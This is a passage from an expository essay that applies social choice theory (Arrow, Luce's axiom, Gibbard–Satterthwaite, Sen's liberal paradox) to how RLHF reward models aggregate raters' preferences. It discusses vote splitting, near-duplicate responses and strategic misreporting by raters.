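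Ge and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this failure. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The rule satisfies the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency, but it assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each rater's ranking, so it gives up unrestricted domain. It also requires solving many small optimisation problems over a fixed list of responses, which is very different from how developers train reward models.

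An and colleagues try to get the effect of a different voting rule from ordinary training by changing the loss. For a comparison in which the first response leads by Δ, their version of Copeland's rule uses

loss = −y × tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²,

where y is 1 if the rater chose the first response and −1 otherwise, and k, τ and λ are settings. The tanh term levels off, so once a response is clearly ahead, a larger lead makes little difference. The squared term stops the scores from growing without limit. A second loss imitates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments.

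An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the Copeland loss gives the majority's choice the higher score. The Bradley–Terry loss does that too, as they point out, and still ranks three or more responses by Borda count. Their other theorem about the Copeland loss uses wins counted from the reward model's own scores, so neither result shows that training would recover the Copeland ranking from the raters' votes.

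Even exact versions of these rules would violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both violate independence, and Ge and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule also violates the Pareto condition when the scores must be linear.

### No dictator

If a developer writes guidelines that rank every response and discards any label that contradicts them, the remaining labels all agree with the guidelines and give a consistent ranking. The ranking also satisfies Arrow's independence condition, because the order of any two responses doesn't depend on how raters view the others.

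When the developer's guidelines determine the ranking, which of Arrow's conditions is violated depends on who counts as a participant. If the developer counts, it is a dictator in Arrow's sense. If only the hired raters count, none of them is a dictator, but the rule violates the Pareto condition because the guidelines can put B above A when every rater prefers A. The second description seems more accurate for most companies, where raters label the data and somebody else writes the guidelines.

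Real guidelines leave many pairs of responses undecided, and raters can fill the gaps, but their preferences can conflict with the guidelines. Suppose the guidelines rank A above B but don't rank C, and all the raters prefer B to C and C to A. No ranking can respect both the guidelines and the raters' unanimous preferences, so the developer has to choose which to override. Overriding the raters can be the right choice, for example if they all prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

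A list of principles written by one person raises the same issue in a milder form, because such a list rarely determines a ranking. In Constitutional AI, the ranking also depends on the AI judge and on whoever trained it.

Principles can still conflict when a single author writes them all. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each rank the responses, and the method uses only those rankings, Arrow's theorem applies with the principles as voters. Either one principle's strict rankings always prevail, or the method violates another of Arrow's conditions. Always putting harmlessness first would make it a "dictator", though that word is plainly too harsh for a deliberate choice of priorities.

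When applied to people, "dictator" is a fair description of who controls the outcome, but it misleads if it suggests that the control is secret or illegitimate, which the theorem doesn't address. A published set of guidelines that its writers have to defend and can revise is quite different from one person's unexplained preferences, though both may fit the definition.

The table compares the methods when every rater has compared every pair. "Kept" means the condition holds for every profile the method accepts, and "given up" means it can fail.

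| Method | Unrestricted domain | Transitive ranking | Pareto condition | Arrow's independence | No dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, free scores (Borda) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Given up | Kept |
| Bradley–Terry, linear scores | Kept | Kept | Given up | Given up | Kept |
| Majority labels, then free scores (Copeland) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Given up | Kept |
| Majority labels, then linear scores | Kept | Kept | Given up | Given up | Kept |
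| Linear rule of Ge and colleagues | Given up | Kept | Kept | Given up | Kept |
| Kemeny's rule, free scores | Kept | Kept | Kept | Given up | Kept |
| Majority vote on each pair, no scores | Kept | Given up | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Guidelines rank everything, author counts as a rater | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Given up |
| Guidelines rank everything, author does not count | Kept | Kept | Given up | Kept | Kept |

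## Are the two conditions called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" the same?

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) objects that standard training assumes "independence of irrelevant alternatives", or IIA, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) objects that it violates IIA. Both are right, because they use the name for different conditions. The first paper means Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, and the second uses roughly Arrow's definition.

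Arrow's independence condition concerns two profiles of rankings over the same responses. If each rater orders A and B the same way in both profiles, the aggregation rule must too.

Luce's axiom applies to choices, whether they come from one person who doesn't always choose the same thing or from people drawn at random from a population. Write P(A | S) for the chance of choosing A from a menu S, meaning the set of options on offer. For any two menus S and T that both contain A and B:

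P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T).

If the axiom holds and no chance is zero, every response has a score r for which

P(A | S) = exp(r(A)) / [sum of exp(r(Z)) over every Z in S].

r(A) can be the log of the probability of choosing A from the full menu. With two responses on the menu, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies Luce's axiom by construction.

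A third condition often goes by the same name. It can be called "winner stability" because it requires the winner to stay the same when a losing option is removed. Arrow added to the confusion by illustrating his own condition with the removal of a candidate from an election.

| Condition | What changes | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | Raters' opinions of other responses | The collective order of A and B |
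| Luce's choice axiom | The other options on the menu | The ratio of the chances of choosing A and B |
| Winner stability | A losing option drops out | The winner |

### Neither condition implies the other

Bradley–Terry training satisfies Luce's axiom and violates Arrow's independence. In the earlier five-rater example, two raters changed their minds about C, and the best-fitting scores went from favouring B over A to favouring A over B. Each set of scores obeys Luce's axiom, because the ratio of B's chance of being chosen to A's is the same whether or not C is available. That ratio is about 1.4 before the change and two thirds after it. Checking Arrow's independence requires comparing the two sets of scores with each other, whereas Luce's axiom applies to each set separately.

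Conversely, a rule can satisfy Arrow's independence but violate Luce's axiom. If a rule draws one rater at random and adopts that rater's ranking, it satisfies Arrow's independence, because the order of A and B depends only on how the drawn rater orders them. Suppose a model has to guess a user's favourite pet and the possible responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Two of four raters put "dog" first, one ranks them cat, feline, dog, and one ranks them feline, cat, dog. When the menu is just "dog" and "cat", each has a one-half chance of coming first. When "feline" is added, "dog" still has a one-half chance, but the chance for "cat" drops to a quarter. The ratio of the chance for "dog" to the chance for "cat" rises from 1 to 2, which violates Luce's axiom.

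Arrow wrote his condition for rules that don't involve chance, so this example uses a slightly extended version, in which the chance that A ranks above B may depend only on how raters order A and B. Pattanaik and Barrett, who study group decisions with probabilistic choices, also assume Luce's axiom and a probabilistic form of Arrow's independence as separate conditions.

Winner stability is different from both. Suppose a rule follows rater 1 when there are three responses and rater 2 when there are two. It satisfies Arrow's independence, because that condition doesn't compare sets of different sizes, but removing a losing response can change the winner.

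A trained reward model's scores are fixed, so deleting a low-scoring response from a list of candidates can't change which one scores highest. But the highest-scoring response can change if the low-scoring one is deleted from the training data and the model is fitted again. With the five raters' original rankings, B comes first if C is in the training data, and A comes first if C is left out.

### Dogs, cats and buses

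The dog, cat and feline example comes from Xu and colleagues. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and cat lovers like "cat" and "feline" equally. A model that obeys Luce's axiom has to give all three words the same score, so it predicts that adding "feline" will cut the share choosing "dog" from a half to a third. But dog lovers have no reason to switch when a second word for a cat is added.

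The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, a year after Luce published the axiom. The usual example involves buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which half of travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and two companies run equally popular red buses. Luce's axiom gives each of the three options a third of the travellers, so two thirds would take a red bus, although only half prefer red.

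A transport planner may have one or two such duplicates to consider, but almost any sentence has many paraphrases. Xu and colleagues conclude that preferences over text don't satisfy the axiom. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Benson and others that also found violations in many datasets of real choices.

The axiom can also fail for a population in which every individual obeys it. Suppose half the raters choose "dog", "cat" and "feline" in the ratio 9:1:1 and the other half in the ratio 1:9:9.

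| | Dog, cat | Dog, cat, feline |
|---|---|---|
| Dog lovers | 90%, 10% | 82%, 9%, 9% |
| Cat lovers | 10%, 90% | 5%, 47%, 47% |
| Everyone | 50%, 50% | 44%, 28%, 28% |

Within each group, the ratio of "dog" to "cat" is the same on both menus. For everyone together it rises from 1 to about 1.5, because "feline" takes most of its share from the cat lovers, who had supplied most of the support for "cat". (Xu and colleagues state that mixtures of this kind satisfy the axiom, but in general that is true only when there is a single type of rater.)

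When raters are mixed, a fitted score also need not equal their average reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can reliably recover that average, even with two Bradley–Terry raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time, both raters might favour A by 0.41 points. Or one might favour A by 11.5 points and the other favour B by 1.4, giving A an average lead of about 5.

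### Three long answers against a short one

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when training assumes Luce's axiom and the data violate it. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and reported similar results for other prompts. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some background. They sampled 200 responses from each model, 100 for training and validation and 100 for testing.

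They then built two training sets of 800 queries. Each query had one response from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. GPT-4 simulated the raters by picking the best response, with an instruction to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 response for about 70% of queries in both sets.

They trained a reward model based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each training set, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs, each with one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. The model trained on pairs matched the simulated rater's choice about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. The model trained on sets of four matched it less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

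The reversal comes from vote splitting. In a pair, GPT-4's response gets 70% of the choices and GPT-3.5's gets 30%, so the best-fitting score for GPT-4 is higher by log(7/3), or 0.85. In a set of four, the three GPT-4 responses share the 70% and get about 23% each, while GPT-3.5's response still gets 30%. The loss for larger sets uses Luce's formula, under which a response chosen more often has a higher score, so GPT-3.5 leads by log(9/7), or 0.25. With only two GPT-4 responses per query, each would have received 35%, and GPT-4 would have stayed ahead.

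Put another way, a reward model with the scores from the paired data would expect the GPT-3.5 response to win one query in eight against three GPT-4 responses. It actually wins three in ten, so training raises its score. (Xu and colleagues make a slip when they illustrate this. They imagine a rater who picks the concise response from a pair two times in five, and say that under the axiom two more informative responses would raise that chance to 2/3. The axiom lowers it to 2/11.)

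The result doesn't depend much on the models being old or the raters being simulated. Any raters would produce it if they split 70 to 30 between two kinds of response and didn't much care which response of their preferred kind they got.

Xu and colleagues also prove a general version. They assume two types of rater, each of whom likes one kind of response and is indifferent within that kind. If the popular kind makes up a larger share of the responses than of the choices in queries that contain both kinds, then with enough data the policy writes almost only the unpopular kind. DPO fails in the same way.

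For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer the popular kind, and the starting model writes it 80% of the time. When a query has four responses that include both kinds, on average 66% of them are the popular kind. That is more than the 60% of raters who prefer it, so training favours the unpopular kind. This failure is more likely when the starting model already suits most people, because raters who prefer the popular kind split their votes among more responses.

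This flaw doesn't show up in pairs. When a pair contains both kinds of response, the popular kind makes up exactly half of it, so any majority is enough to put that kind ahead. Larger sets occur in practice, for instance when a model suggests several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs, but they do not test the idea. The result depends on how the developer converts them. One method counts the chosen response as beating each of the others. If raters choose the one GPT-3.5 response over three GPT-4 responses in 30 of 100 queries, this method gives GPT-3.5 90 wins over GPT-4 (30 × 3) and only 70 losses, so it still comes out ahead. Full rankings, like those used for InstructGPT, avoid this because a rater who wants an informative answer would place all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 one.

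Pairwise comparisons also leave out information about how a rater's values for different responses are correlated. Someone who likes "cat", for example, probably also likes "feline". Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a model that allows such correlations, and prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many versions of it fit the same pairwise data. If raters split evenly on every pair from "cat", "feline" and "dog", then "cat" and "feline" might be near-synonyms or unrelated. Choices among all three responses distinguish these cases, since "dog" gets about half the choices in the first case and a third in the second. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that best-of-three choices identify the model uniquely, apart from shifts and rescalings that don't affect any choice. So the larger queries that caused errors in the reward model in Xu and colleagues' experiment also contain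 the information needed to correct them, but a developer has to drop Luce's axiom to use it.

Comparing responses in pairs doesn't protect every training method either. Inclusive learning is meant to make a policy reflect the spread of opinion, and it treats the log of the policy's probability for a response as that response's reward. If 60% of raters prefer one kind of response to another, each response of the popular kind ends up 1.5 times as likely as each of the unpopular kind. With 10 popular responses and 100 unpopular ones, the policy produces an unpopular one 87% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour ideas that take many words to express, because long texts have more paraphrases.

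### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicates can also distort how an ordinary reward model trained on pairs ranks responses, because it ranks them by Borda count. Suppose seven of ten raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other three rank them B, C, A. A has 14 points, B has 13 and C has 3. If we add C′, a paraphrase of C that every rater ranks immediately below it, A rises to 21 points but B rises to 23. B now ranks first, although seven of the ten raters still think A is best.

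Voting theorists call a rule "independent of clones" if it is unaffected by such additions. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this condition in 1987. Conitzer and colleagues recommended it for RLHF because chatbot responses are often very similar. Procaccia and colleagues adapted it to responses that are merely close. They require that when a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same reward and all the existing rewards stay nearly the same. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this requirement.

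Their remedy gives each response a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Training then minimises

−[sum of w(A) × w(B) × P(A beats B) × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all ordered pairs] + (λ/2) × [sum of w(A) × r(A)² over all responses],

where λ controls a penalty on large scores. In the ten-rater example, C and C′ would share the weight that C had alone, and A would stay ahead if the original three responses had equal weights.

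Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-duplicates if raters' preferences change only gradually with distance. They also tried it on one prompt, using language models to write and rate the answers. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard method's rewards much more than the weighted method's.

The guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Developers usually convert each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. "He won" and "he never won" might be close by this measure, although raters would treat them very differently. The method also doesn't restore Arrow's independence, because it is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training when the responses are all distinct and have equal weights.

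### A test with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing standard RLHF with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can pick a response at random but always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. They say their experiment shows that methods based on maximal lotteries satisfy IIA.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, to name a favourite colour. They drew 2,048 comparisons from the preferences of five imaginary people, who rank blue, red and green as the earlier five raters originally ranked A, B and C. They also made a second dataset without green. Standard RLHF produced a policy that nearly always answered red when green was in the data and blue when it wasn't. The policy trained to imitate a maximal lottery nearly always answered blue in both cases.

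This experiment tested winner stability, because it removed a colour and left everyone's ranking of the other two unchanged. The paper's definition of IIA compares different profiles, but the experiment used only one, in which blue is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is still the Condorcet winner after a rival drops out, so any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one would pass. Copeland's rule is one such rule, and it violates Arrow's independence.

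Their next experiment provides a case where winner stability fails. Three people rank the colours as red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green. This is a Condorcet cycle, and the trained policy named each colour about a third of the time, as a maximal lottery should. If green is removed, the maximal lottery picks blue every time, because two of the three people prefer blue to red. Blue's chance rises from a third to certainty and red's falls from a third to zero, which also violates Luce's axiom.

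Comparing profiles gives the same result. If all three colours stay available but everyone moves green to last place without changing their order of red and blue, blue becomes the Condorcet winner. The lottery again goes from giving each colour a one-third chance to choosing blue every time.

Maximal lotteries handle duplicates better. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding an exact copy of a response makes no difference, but a near-duplicate can change the lottery however close it is. For example, if slightly more than half of raters prefer a reworded version of the Condorcet winner to the original, and the new version also beats every other response, all the probability moves to the new version, though users would hardly notice the change.

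Maximal lotteries satisfy Arrow's independence when the condition is applied to collective comparisons between lotteries, according to a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite. In the colour cycle, the group prefers blue to red by two to one, whatever anyone thinks of green. But a user sees only the policy's answer, and how often that answer is "red" also depends on the comparisons with green.

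## Does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem mean that raters can steer the result by misreporting?

In principle, raters can steer the result, because under almost any rule for picking a winning response, some rater will sometimes do better by misreporting. The theorem does not show how often this happens, whether a rater could recognise the opportunity, or whether real raters try.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept every possible combination of rankings and pick one response without using chance. If at least three responses can win, a strategyproof rule of this kind must have a dictator, which here means a rater whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

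Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two possible winners, because a vote for the response you like less can only help it win. A rater who compares two responses would therefore have no reason to lie if the label affected only that pair. In training, though, each label also affects how the reward model scores other pairs.

### The link to Arrow's theorem

Gibbard and Satterthwaite both used Arrow's theorem in their original proofs. These proofs turn a strategyproof rule for picking winners into a rule for ranking. The argument is shorter if we assume that no rater ranks two responses as tied and ignore responses that can never win.

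The proof relies mainly on the fact that if A wins under a strategyproof rule, A must still win after a rater changes their ranking without moving any response from below A to above it. Suppose B won instead. If the rater originally preferred B to A, they could have got B by reporting the new ranking. If they originally preferred A to B, they still do, and could get A back by reporting the old ranking. Either way, the rule would not be strategyproof. It follows that a response wins whenever every rater ranks it first.

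1. To compare A and B, move both to the top of every ranking, keep each rater's order of the two, and see which wins. No third response can win, because it would go on winning after every rater moved A into first place.
2. These comparisons satisfy Arrow's independence, because rearranging the lower responses doesn't change the winner. They also satisfy the Pareto condition, because if everyone prefers A to B, then A is first in every ranking.
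3. They can't form a cycle. If A, B and C did, move all three to the top of every ranking. One of them wins, say A. In the cycle A loses to one of the others, say C. But moving B below both leaves A the winner, so A beats C after all.
4. By Arrow's theorem, the resulting ranking has a dictator. If the original rule picked A when the dictator's favourite was B, A would still win after both moved to the top. A would then rank above B, against the dictator's preference. So the dictator's favourite always wins.

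### A misreport that works

Take a reward model with free scores and complete comparisons, which ranks responses by Borda count. Suppose three raters have these honest rankings of four responses:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Rater 2 | B | A | D | C |
| Rater 3 | C | B | A | D |

B wins, and it is also the Condorcet winner. Rater 1 would rather have A, and can get it by moving B from second place to last:

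| Rater 1 reports | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (honest) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C, D, B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the fitted Bradley–Terry model, B leads A by about 0.44 before the misreport and trails A by 0.37 afterwards. With β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy would go from writing B 99% of the time to writing A 95% of the time.

Rater 1 compared A and B truthfully but gave false labels for B against C and B against D. Those labels affect how A ranks against B only because the Borda count violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

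The tactic can backfire. If rater 2 also buries the main rival, by reporting B, D, C, A, then C wins with six points, even though it is rater 2's last choice and rater 1's third.

### Rules that use chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules without chance, so it doesn't fully apply to a language model, which usually samples its answers. Gibbard extended the theorem to random rules in 1977. A random rule is strategyproof if misreporting never improves a rater's result on average, for any values of the responses that fit the rater's ranking.

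Gibbard proved that every such rule is equivalent to picking a simpler rule at random. Each simpler rule either uses only one rater's ranking or chooses between two fixed responses. If the rule must also never pick a response that every rater likes less than some other response, the only rules left are random dictatorships, which draw one rater at random, with odds fixed in advance, and pick that rater's favourite response.

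The extra requirement rules out some alternatives. Suppose a model draws two of the four responses at random, draws a rater, and gives the one of the two that rater prefers. Each response then appears in proportion to its Borda count: B 39% of the time, A 33%, C 22% and D 6%. Rater 1's misreport would leave A at 33% and shift 11 percentage points from B to C and D, which rater 1 likes less. So raters can't gain by misreporting if the Borda count only sets the odds, but they can if the policy strongly favours the highest score. The drawback is that users sometimes get D, although every rater prefers both A and B.

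Under a random dictatorship, the model would in effect draw a rater for each prompt and give the answer that rater would like. If 60% of raters preferred one response and 40% another, users would see them in those proportions, instead of the 98% and 2% that strong optimisation produced in an earlier example. A rater's labels would count only when that rater was drawn, so nobody could gain by lying. But a compromise that everyone ranked second would never appear, and a dangerous answer that one rater in a thousand liked best would appear one time in a thousand. Gibbard thought the method left too much to chance.

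A developer wouldn't need a separate model for each rater. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that repeatedly chooses between two given responses. They assume that raters' values are linear in known features, and that the developer knows which choices the model will face. They prove that a single set of model weights can then give each rater the average value they would get under a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Only the averages have to match, so the answers to particular prompts may differ.

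They also find that ordinary RLHF can give each rater the same average value as they would get if the model asked a randomly drawn rater about each pair. This holds if the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, and picks each response with the probability that the fitted reward model predicts. If raters also label without noise, the procedure is strategyproof.

The Borda example doesn't contradict that result, because its policy step pushed the probabilities far beyond the reward model's predictions. Noise also matters, because a rater who leans towards A and honestly picks it 73% of the time could gain by picking it every time.

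### What strategyproof training costs

Many proposals for handling disagreement estimate each rater's preferences separately and then look for a policy that is good for the group. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two such methods reward lying. In their first example, with labels added, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Response A scores ½ on both, and response B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth.

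If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against B's ¾, and the first rater gets ½. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to ½, B wins, and the first rater gets ¾.

A method that protects whoever is worst off has the same weakness. If the second rater values brevity and warmth at half a point each and both raters report honestly, the method picks A, which gives each rater ½. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, A appears to give that rater nothing, and the method switches to B.

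The damage can be much larger than in these examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater among many slightly prefers a response that has a feature nobody values. The rater claims to care intensely about that feature, so the method picks that response, and the group loses nearly all the value.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, no more than 1/k of the best possible average value. To see why, suppose each rater has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them rank the same compromise second, at a value just below 1. The compromise gives an average of nearly 1, and any favourite gives about 1/k. A dictatorship, random or not, picks one rater's favourite, so with ten raters it loses about nine tenths of the available value. A rule confined to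 two responses fails when those two are worthless to everyone. More data doesn't help, because the bound holds even when the raters' reports are fully known.

(For policies that use chance, the published proof assumes that a rule using one rater's ranking always picks that rater's favourite. Gibbard's theorem also allows a coin toss between the rater's top two, which would produce the compromise half the time. The 1/k limit survives if the compromise sits further down every ranking and is still worth almost as much as the favourites.)

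Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the available value when a few people feel strongly and most people lean weakly the other way. Real preferences may be less extreme. When they tested random dictatorship on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, it lost only a limited share of the best achievable total in each. The language-model data came from 2,387 raters. Random dictatorship left some of them worse off than if the model had picked between the two responses by coin toss, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total value.

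These results depend on how well the researchers could measure strength of preference. They inferred it from how consistently each person's choices followed a set of features (15 for the language-model responses). Someone who cared a lot but chose erratically would look nearly indifferent, so the data could understate the strong minority preferences that make a random dictatorship perform poorly.

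### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the 1/k limit under additional assumptions. It is based on an old idea from voting over options on a line, where choosing the median position is strategyproof.

1. Fit a separate linear Bradley–Terry reward for each rater.
2. Put a margin of error around each rater's weights.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, and do so for every combination of weights within the margins.
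4. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose a rater likes detail, but the median weight on detail is negative. Claiming to like detail even more leaves the median where it is, and claiming to dislike it can only push the median further down. With exact knowledge of everyone's reported weights, honesty is always a best strategy. With estimated weights, a rater might still gain a little, but with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

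constant × κ × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n],

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly that rater's comparisons cover the things a policy might do. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain.

The method needs each rater's comparisons to be informative about every policy that a misreport might produce, whereas the usual guarantees need good data only about the best policy. It also assumes that a policy can set each feature anywhere in its range, independently of the others. This is implausible for text, since a response can't be both as short as possible and as detailed as possible. Without this assumption, the argument for taking the median one feature at a time no longer holds.

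Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average value by two terms. With k raters and n comparisons per rater, the first term grows like k√(d/n), so it vanishes as raters are added only if n grows faster than k². The second shrinks like √(d/k) as k grows, and they conclude from this that the policy approaches the best one.

The conclusion is too strong because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join, which is true if opinion is spread symmetrically but can fail otherwise. Suppose a third of raters give detail a weight of 1 and the rest give it −0.1. The average is about 0.27, so the policy with the highest average value is as detailed as possible. The median is −0.1, so the method makes the policy as terse as possible, however many raters take part. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration because the result doesn't depend on how strongly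 raters feel, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect the strong feelings of an honest minority.

### Who would misreport?

The theorems assume that raters care which response wins. Many paid raters have little reason to, since they may never use the model. They care about their pay and about passing quality checks. If a developer scores them on agreement with others, the safest choice is to give the answer they expect most others to give.

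*Aggregation* describes a similar problem in a classroom where students marked each other's work and earned credit for accuracy. A student who gave everyone 80% could score 96% for accuracy without reading anything. The same kind of incentive would hide disagreement among raters. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair and half of the minority votes with the expected majority, the split becomes 80 to 20 and the gap in reward rises from 0.41 to 1.39.

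Quality checks can also make a strategyproof method open to manipulation. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee for random dictatorships holds only if each rater's chance of selection doesn't depend on what they report. If a developer checks quality by giving more weight to raters who usually agree with the majority, a rater with unusual views can gain influence by hiding some of them.

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have more reason to misreport, because they will live with the result, but each has little influence on it. In the four-response example, rater 1 supplied a third of the data and knew that B was the response A had to beat. If 3,000 people held the same three rankings in equal numbers, more than half of the thousand who agree with rater 1 would have to bury B before A could win. Ordinary users also see only one or two responses at a time and don't know how others have voted.

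An organised group could overcome both obstacles, especially if it could supply a large share of the ratings. It wouldn't need to know about particular rivals, because it could favour one trait, such as a political slant, wherever it appeared. The reward model's shared weights would then spread the effect to other prompts. A developer who recruits raters and knows who they are can limit this more easily than one who trains on anonymous ratings.

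The work on strategyproof RLHF doesn't establish how often raters misreport to steer the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters may lie and prove what follows. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit preferences to people's choices and treat those choices as sincere. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common problems than strategic raters. That seems plausible for paid work, though it is their judgment rather than something they measured.

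Developers can test how much a rater could gain by misreporting. People who train neural networks to run auctions use a measure called regret, which is the most a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that these tests can make a system look safer than it is, because the computer search for the most beneficial misreport may miss it. A similar test on a reward model would measure raters' incentive to misreport, but not how many of them act on it.

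Labels alone can't show whether a rater is misreporting. A rater who reports the ranking A, C, D, B to keep B from winning produces the same data as a rater who really does like B least. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how the same people answer when their answers have no effect on the model.

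## What does Sen's liberal paradox say about a model that should respect personal choices?

Some of what an assistant writes mainly concerns the person who asked for it. Whether it swears or writes explicit fiction for them seems to be their own business, and a vote among all raters looks like the wrong way to decide it. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from a similar complaint, that majority decisions are illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Sen proved that even a very small guarantee of personal choice can conflict with following unanimous preferences.

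The theorem covers rules that take everyone's rankings and choose at least one of the available options. It has three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Pareto condition: if everyone prefers X to Y, the rule never chooses Y when X is available.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. If a decisive person prefers X to Y, the rule never chooses Y when X is available, and the same holds with X and Y reversed.

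No rule meets all three conditions. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't require a collective ranking, so it still applies to a rule that chooses a response without ranking the rest. It also has no separate independence condition, although a personal say already contains some independence because it depends only on how one person ranks one pair.

### Two readers and one novel

Sen's example involves two people, called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather make Prude read it.

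| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Each of them is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does.

1. Prude prefers "nobody reads" to "Prude reads", so his say rules out "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads", so his say rules out "nobody reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto condition rules out "Lewd reads".

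No option is left to choose. Any two personal pairs that share one option lead to the same contradiction, with the options relabeled. If two people are each decisive over the same pair, they contradict each other whenever they disagree about it.

In the remaining case, the two pairs share no option. Suppose one person decides between X and Y and ranks the options W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, while another decides between Z and W and ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Their personal choices rule out Y and W. Both prefer Y to Z and W to X, and if everyone else does too, the Pareto condition rules out Z and X, leaving none to choose.

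The example is a little odd because there is only one copy of the book. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two choices aren't independent, since at most one person can read it. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, call the example a classical allocation problem, in which a planner gives one object to one of several people.

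AI assistants don't have this limitation. Suppose Ada and Ben each have their own assistant, with a setting that allows explicit fiction. Ada thinks such fiction is bad for people and worries more about its effect on Ben than on herself. Ben wants it for himself, but is even keener for Ada to loosen up. They rank the four combinations by whose assistant writes it:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
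|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Neither | Ada's only | Ben's only | Both |
| Ben | Both | Ada's only | Ben's only | Neither |

Ada prefers her setting off whatever Ben's is, so her say over it rules out "Ada's only" and "both". Ben prefers his on whatever Ada's is, so his say rules out "neither". That leaves "Ben's only", but both of them prefer "Ada's only" to it, so the Pareto condition rules out the last option.

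Standard RLHF avoids the contradiction by giving up minimal liberalism. Its loss treats all raters alike, so no one gets the final say over choices that are personal to them. This does no harm on questions of fact, but on questions of taste it can let the majority decide what everyone else's assistant will write.

### Mishra's three statements

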